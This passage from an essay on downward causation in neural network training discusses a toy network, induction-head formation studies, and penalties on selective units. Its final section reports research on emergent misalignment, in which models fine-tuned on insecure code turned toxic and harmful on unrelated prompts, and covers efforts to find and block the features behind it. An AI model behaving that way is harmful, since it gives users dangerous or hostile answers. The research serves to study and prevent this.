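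Ohmura and Kuniyoshi argue that this avoids Kim's objection because the neurons adjust their own synapses to reduce the error, so the whole doesn't have to act on them. But Kim's argument doesn't depend on what adjusts the synapses. The weights and inputs determine the mismatch, and together with the update rule they determine the new weights. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi also chose the equation themselves, and they leave open how a brain would settle on one. The experiment shows that gradient descent reduces a mismatch when someone adds it to the loss, which it would do for almost any quantity that varies smoothly with the weights.

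### Same behavior, different changes

The network with weights 1 and 2 doubles its input, and so does every other network in this table. All of them have the same behavior in the strict sense, not just the same output for one example. Each row shows a single training step with the same input and target:

| Weights before | Output before | Change in *w*₁ | Change in *w*₂ | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
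| 1 and 2 | 2 | +0.2 | +0.1 | 2.52 |
| 2 and 1 | 2 | +0.1 | +0.2 | 2.52 |
| −1 and −2 | 2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 2.52 |
| 4 and 0.5 | 2 | +0.05 | +0.4 | 3.645 |

The model's behavior does not meet realization independence, the condition that a higher-level state has the same effect no matter how its parts realize it. An output of 2 raises *w*₁ by 0.2 in one network and by 0.1 in another, and lowers it in a third.

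Woodward allows that the condition can fail for one effect and hold for another, so a coarser description of the effect might meet it. The output after the step is a coarser description, but it also varies with the weights, since it equals 2.02 + (*w*₁² + *w*₂²)/10. It is 2.52 in three of the rows because those networks have the same two weights, in a different order or with both signs reversed.

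"The output rises" does pass, since that expression is always greater than 2, but the effect is a later behavior of the whole network, not a change in one of its parts. A description of the part can also pass. In every row, *w*₁ moves away from zero, as it must in any network of this kind whose output is 2. So an output between 0 and the target always increases the magnitude of *w*₁, whichever weights produce that output.

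That claim holds because the network is so simple. In a large network, two units in the same layer can swap all their incoming and outgoing connections without changing the mapping. Training then changes each unit's weights as it would have changed the other's. The network's behavior therefore can't determine what will happen to a particular weight, though it might determine that some unit will come to do a certain job. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite similar findings from language models. Across stages of training and model sizes, the general mechanisms for a task stayed much the same while the particular components involved kept changing.

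### Selection among networks

Natural selection, Campbell's example of downward causation, also changes parts according to how a whole performs. A breeder could apply selection to the small network by making three variants, with weights (1, 2), (2, 1) and (1.5, 2), and keeping the one whose output is closest to 3. The outputs are 2, 2 and 3, so the breeder would keep the third.

Survival here depends only on the output, so variants that output 2 have the same fate even though their weights differ. The behavior therefore meets realization independence with respect to survival, but not with respect to the changes that gradient descent makes to a weight. However, the breeder only changes which variants are left and never alters a weight, whereas gradient descent changes a particular weight in a particular network. Selection is thus the better example of a process that responds only to the whole,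 and training is the better example of one that scores a whole and then alters its parts. Neither involves a whole acting on its parts at the same moment, unless we treat many training steps as one moment, as Campbell did with generations.

### The formation of induction heads

Researchers study how the score affects larger components by changing something about training and observing which components form. Unlike a prompt contrast, such an experiment can produce a model with a different mapping. The most studied component is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text and "A" occurs again, the head attends to the earlier "B" and makes the model more likely to predict "B" next. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that marks each token with the one before it.

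Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In-context learning improved sharply in the same window. It was measured as how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, and this difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. Before the change, an earlier appearance of the name "Dursley" in a passage of *Harry Potter* did little to improve a model's predictions. Afterward the model predicted the name's repeated syllables well, but it also wrongly predicted "Dursley" at the first mention of "Mrs Potter".

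Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture to let a single head look up a token by what came before it. Models with one layer, which normally never form induction heads, then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In small trained models, removing the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that removing a head shows only that the finished model needs it, not that its formation produced the ability. The architecture experiment does bear on formation, but it changes the model's parts rather than what the score rewards.

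Multiplying the two weights in the small network is enough to explain the suddenness, without a new cause at the level of the whole. If both weights start at 0.1, each changes slowly at first because its rate of change is proportional to the other weight. The output starts at 0.01 and reaches 0.13 after five steps and 1.31 after ten. If someone instead holds *w*₂ at √3, the error shrinks by 30 percent at every step, with no slow start or jump.

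Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, used a similar toy model and then tried the same thing on real two-layer transformers. The task was to label a handwritten character after seeing two labeled ones. Accuracy stayed near 50 percent for a long time before rising to 99.99 percent. The researchers then trained new networks while supplying some of the computations in finished form, a method they call clamping. When they supplied the first layer's work, the jump took about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. When they supplied everything except copying the label to the output, learning was smooth. They concluded that three smoothly developing subcircuits interact to produce the jump. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found something similar in a minimal model described by 19 quantities. Only three of them made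 up the induction head, and training those three alone produced it slightly sooner.

Clamping is a bottom-up experiment because researchers set some of a network's parts throughout training and record how the whole network performs. It also shows that the task only loosely determines which part learns to perform it. Singh and colleagues trained networks with only one active head in the second layer, and each head they chose learned the task, though some learned faster than others.

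### Changing the text and changing the score

A researcher can also change a network's training data instead of its parts. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how much each sample of training text contributed to induction heads in four small Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters. The most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of meaningless characters. The researchers then retrained the models with up to a tenth of the samples removed or repeated. Removing influential samples delayed the formation of the heads and repeating them sped it up, whereas doing the same to random samples made almost no difference. The heads eventually reached similar strength either way, and they continued to develop even when the researchers ignored 95 percent of the samples in the critical window.

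The effect also depends on the state of the network. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), giving more weight to tokens that fit the induction pattern sped up the formation of induction heads at some stages of training but delayed or prevented it at earlier ones. This doesn't clearly show that realization independence fails, because the network's behavior also differs between stages. Other features of training have steadier effects. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that a simple equation using batch size and context size predicts when the heads form, regardless of model size.

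In the Pythia experiments the training text changed, so both the network's inputs and its scores differed. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, kept the text the same and changed only which outputs counted toward the loss. They trained a billion-parameter model in the usual way, and another with a loss that skipped every token an induction head could have predicted by copying. This removed 31.7 percent of the tokens from the loss, although the model still received them as input. They trained a third model, for only 5,000 steps, with a loss that skipped the same number of tokens at random.

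At step 5,000, the researchers tested how well each model continued a random sequence when seeing it for the second time. The usual model was right 93.7 percent of the time, the model with random skipping 93.5 percent, and the model without a score for copying 13.3 percent. The researchers also tested whether attention heads attended to the right earlier token, and 12 of 128 heads in the usual model scored above 80 percent at some point, compared with only one in the model without a score for copying.

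Like the voltage clamp, this experiment cut one of the two causal links in a loop and left the other in place. The outputs at the skipped positions still depended on the weights, but the later weights no longer depended on those outputs. Most of the induction heads then failed to form, so the scores for copying must normally help to produce them. This is the best evidence here that a model's behavior can change its components. But the weights respond to many separate errors, one for each scored position, rather than to a single evaluation of the whole model.

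The results also make induction heads look less important than Olsson and colleagues had suggested. Şahin and colleagues tested the models on 34 tasks that in principle can't be solved just by copying from the text, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". The model that wasn't scored on copying averaged 19.5 percent and the usual model 20.6 percent. When the answer never appeared among the examples, the first model averaged 22.1 percent and the usual model 15.1 percent. Şahin and colleagues also found that the common measure of in-context learning, which compares the loss on early and late tokens, mostly tracks copying. Chen and colleagues used a measure of this kind to conclude that induction heads drive in-context learning, so their result may show little more than that induction heads help with copying. Şahin and colleagues' main comparison used one training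 run per model, though two further runs and a larger model showed similar trends.

### Suppressing selective units

The loss can also score the parts directly. Many units in image classifiers are selective, meaning that they respond much more to one class of image than to the others. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured this as (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is a unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and *b* is its average for the rest. They then trained networks with an extra term:

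loss = usual loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. In ResNet18, a network trained on small photographs, an α of −1 reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy on new images from 51.57 to 53.60 percent. When selectivity fell to 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. Rewarding selectivity always reduced accuracy, to around 25 percent at the highest setting. In another network, ResNet20, reducing selectivity by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points.

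This experiment changes the mapping, but it is bottom-up because the added term concerns the units and the researchers record how well the whole network classifies. The update rule is the same as in ordinary training. Gradient descent lowers whatever number researchers give it, so nothing in the procedure itself makes it a way for wholes to affect their parts.

If selective units are mostly unnecessary, it is odd that networks develop them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) trained the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Selectivity in its early and middle layers rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images), then fell over the next few. Strongly penalizing selectivity in those layers from the start made the network less accurate throughout training, but the same penalty from the second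 epoch onward made little difference. When the researchers lifted an early penalty after a few epochs, the network took more than 20 epochs to recover.

These units hardly matter in the finished network, but they may have been components of the process by which it learned, so studying only the finished network could miss their role. The evidence for this role is good but not decisive, since a penalty that strong could disrupt the first epoch in other ways, and Ranadive and colleagues don't know how early selectivity helps. Reducing selectivity improved ResNet18 but not ResNet20, and in the last part of ResNet-50 the selective units remained important throughout. Biderman and colleagues therefore overgeneralize when they summarize the two studies as showing that selective neurons damage performance and are a vestige of early training.

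### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a smaller set of examples, so it too changes the mapping and not just the input. Its effects can extend far beyond those examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then behaved in toxic and harmful ways on general prompts unrelated to code. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

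The educational examples are an important control because they also contained insecure code. Learning to write such code therefore isn't enough to produce the broad effect. The effect depends on how the answer relates to the request, as one would expect if training changes a mapping from requests to answers and not a stock of outputs.

According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect occurs across model families and sizes, even when training adjusts only one very small addition to the weights. But the strength of the effect is uncertain, because the usual measure can give substantially different results for the same outputs depending on the judge and the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned. The measure also doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

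Emergent misalignment supports the case against downward causation. The loss scored only the models' answers to requests for code, so their behavior on other prompts couldn't have affected the weights. That behavior changed because the weights changed. In the small network, one step of training with an input of 1 likewise changes the output for an input of 2 from 4 to 5.04, although the loss didn't score that output.

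In the small network, every output depends on the same two weights, so a change for one input has to affect the others. A language model has billions of weights and could in principle learn about code without changing what it does elsewhere. Researchers still dispute why it doesn't. Some evidence comes from models that became misaligned after fine-tuning on different narrow datasets, such as harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that separately fine-tuned models have similar activation directions associated with misaligned answers, and that shifting the activations along these directions changes the models' behavior.

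*BLOCK-EM* (2026) tests whether such internal features matter while the misalignment is developing. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a small set of features that could produce misaligned answers when strengthened and repair them when weakened. They then blocked those features during fine-tuning, which reduced the broad misalignment. This is stronger evidence than steering a finished model, because the features evidently contribute to the development of misalignment as well as to the finished model's behavior. It is also another bottom-up experiment, since the researchers restricted some of the model's parts and observed the effect on the whole.

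The features seem to build on what was already in the model before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on a test question before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterward. Fine-tuning also shifted activations on the training and test prompts in similar directions. They tested whether different learning schedules could teach the narrow task equally well with less broad misalignment, but none clearly did.
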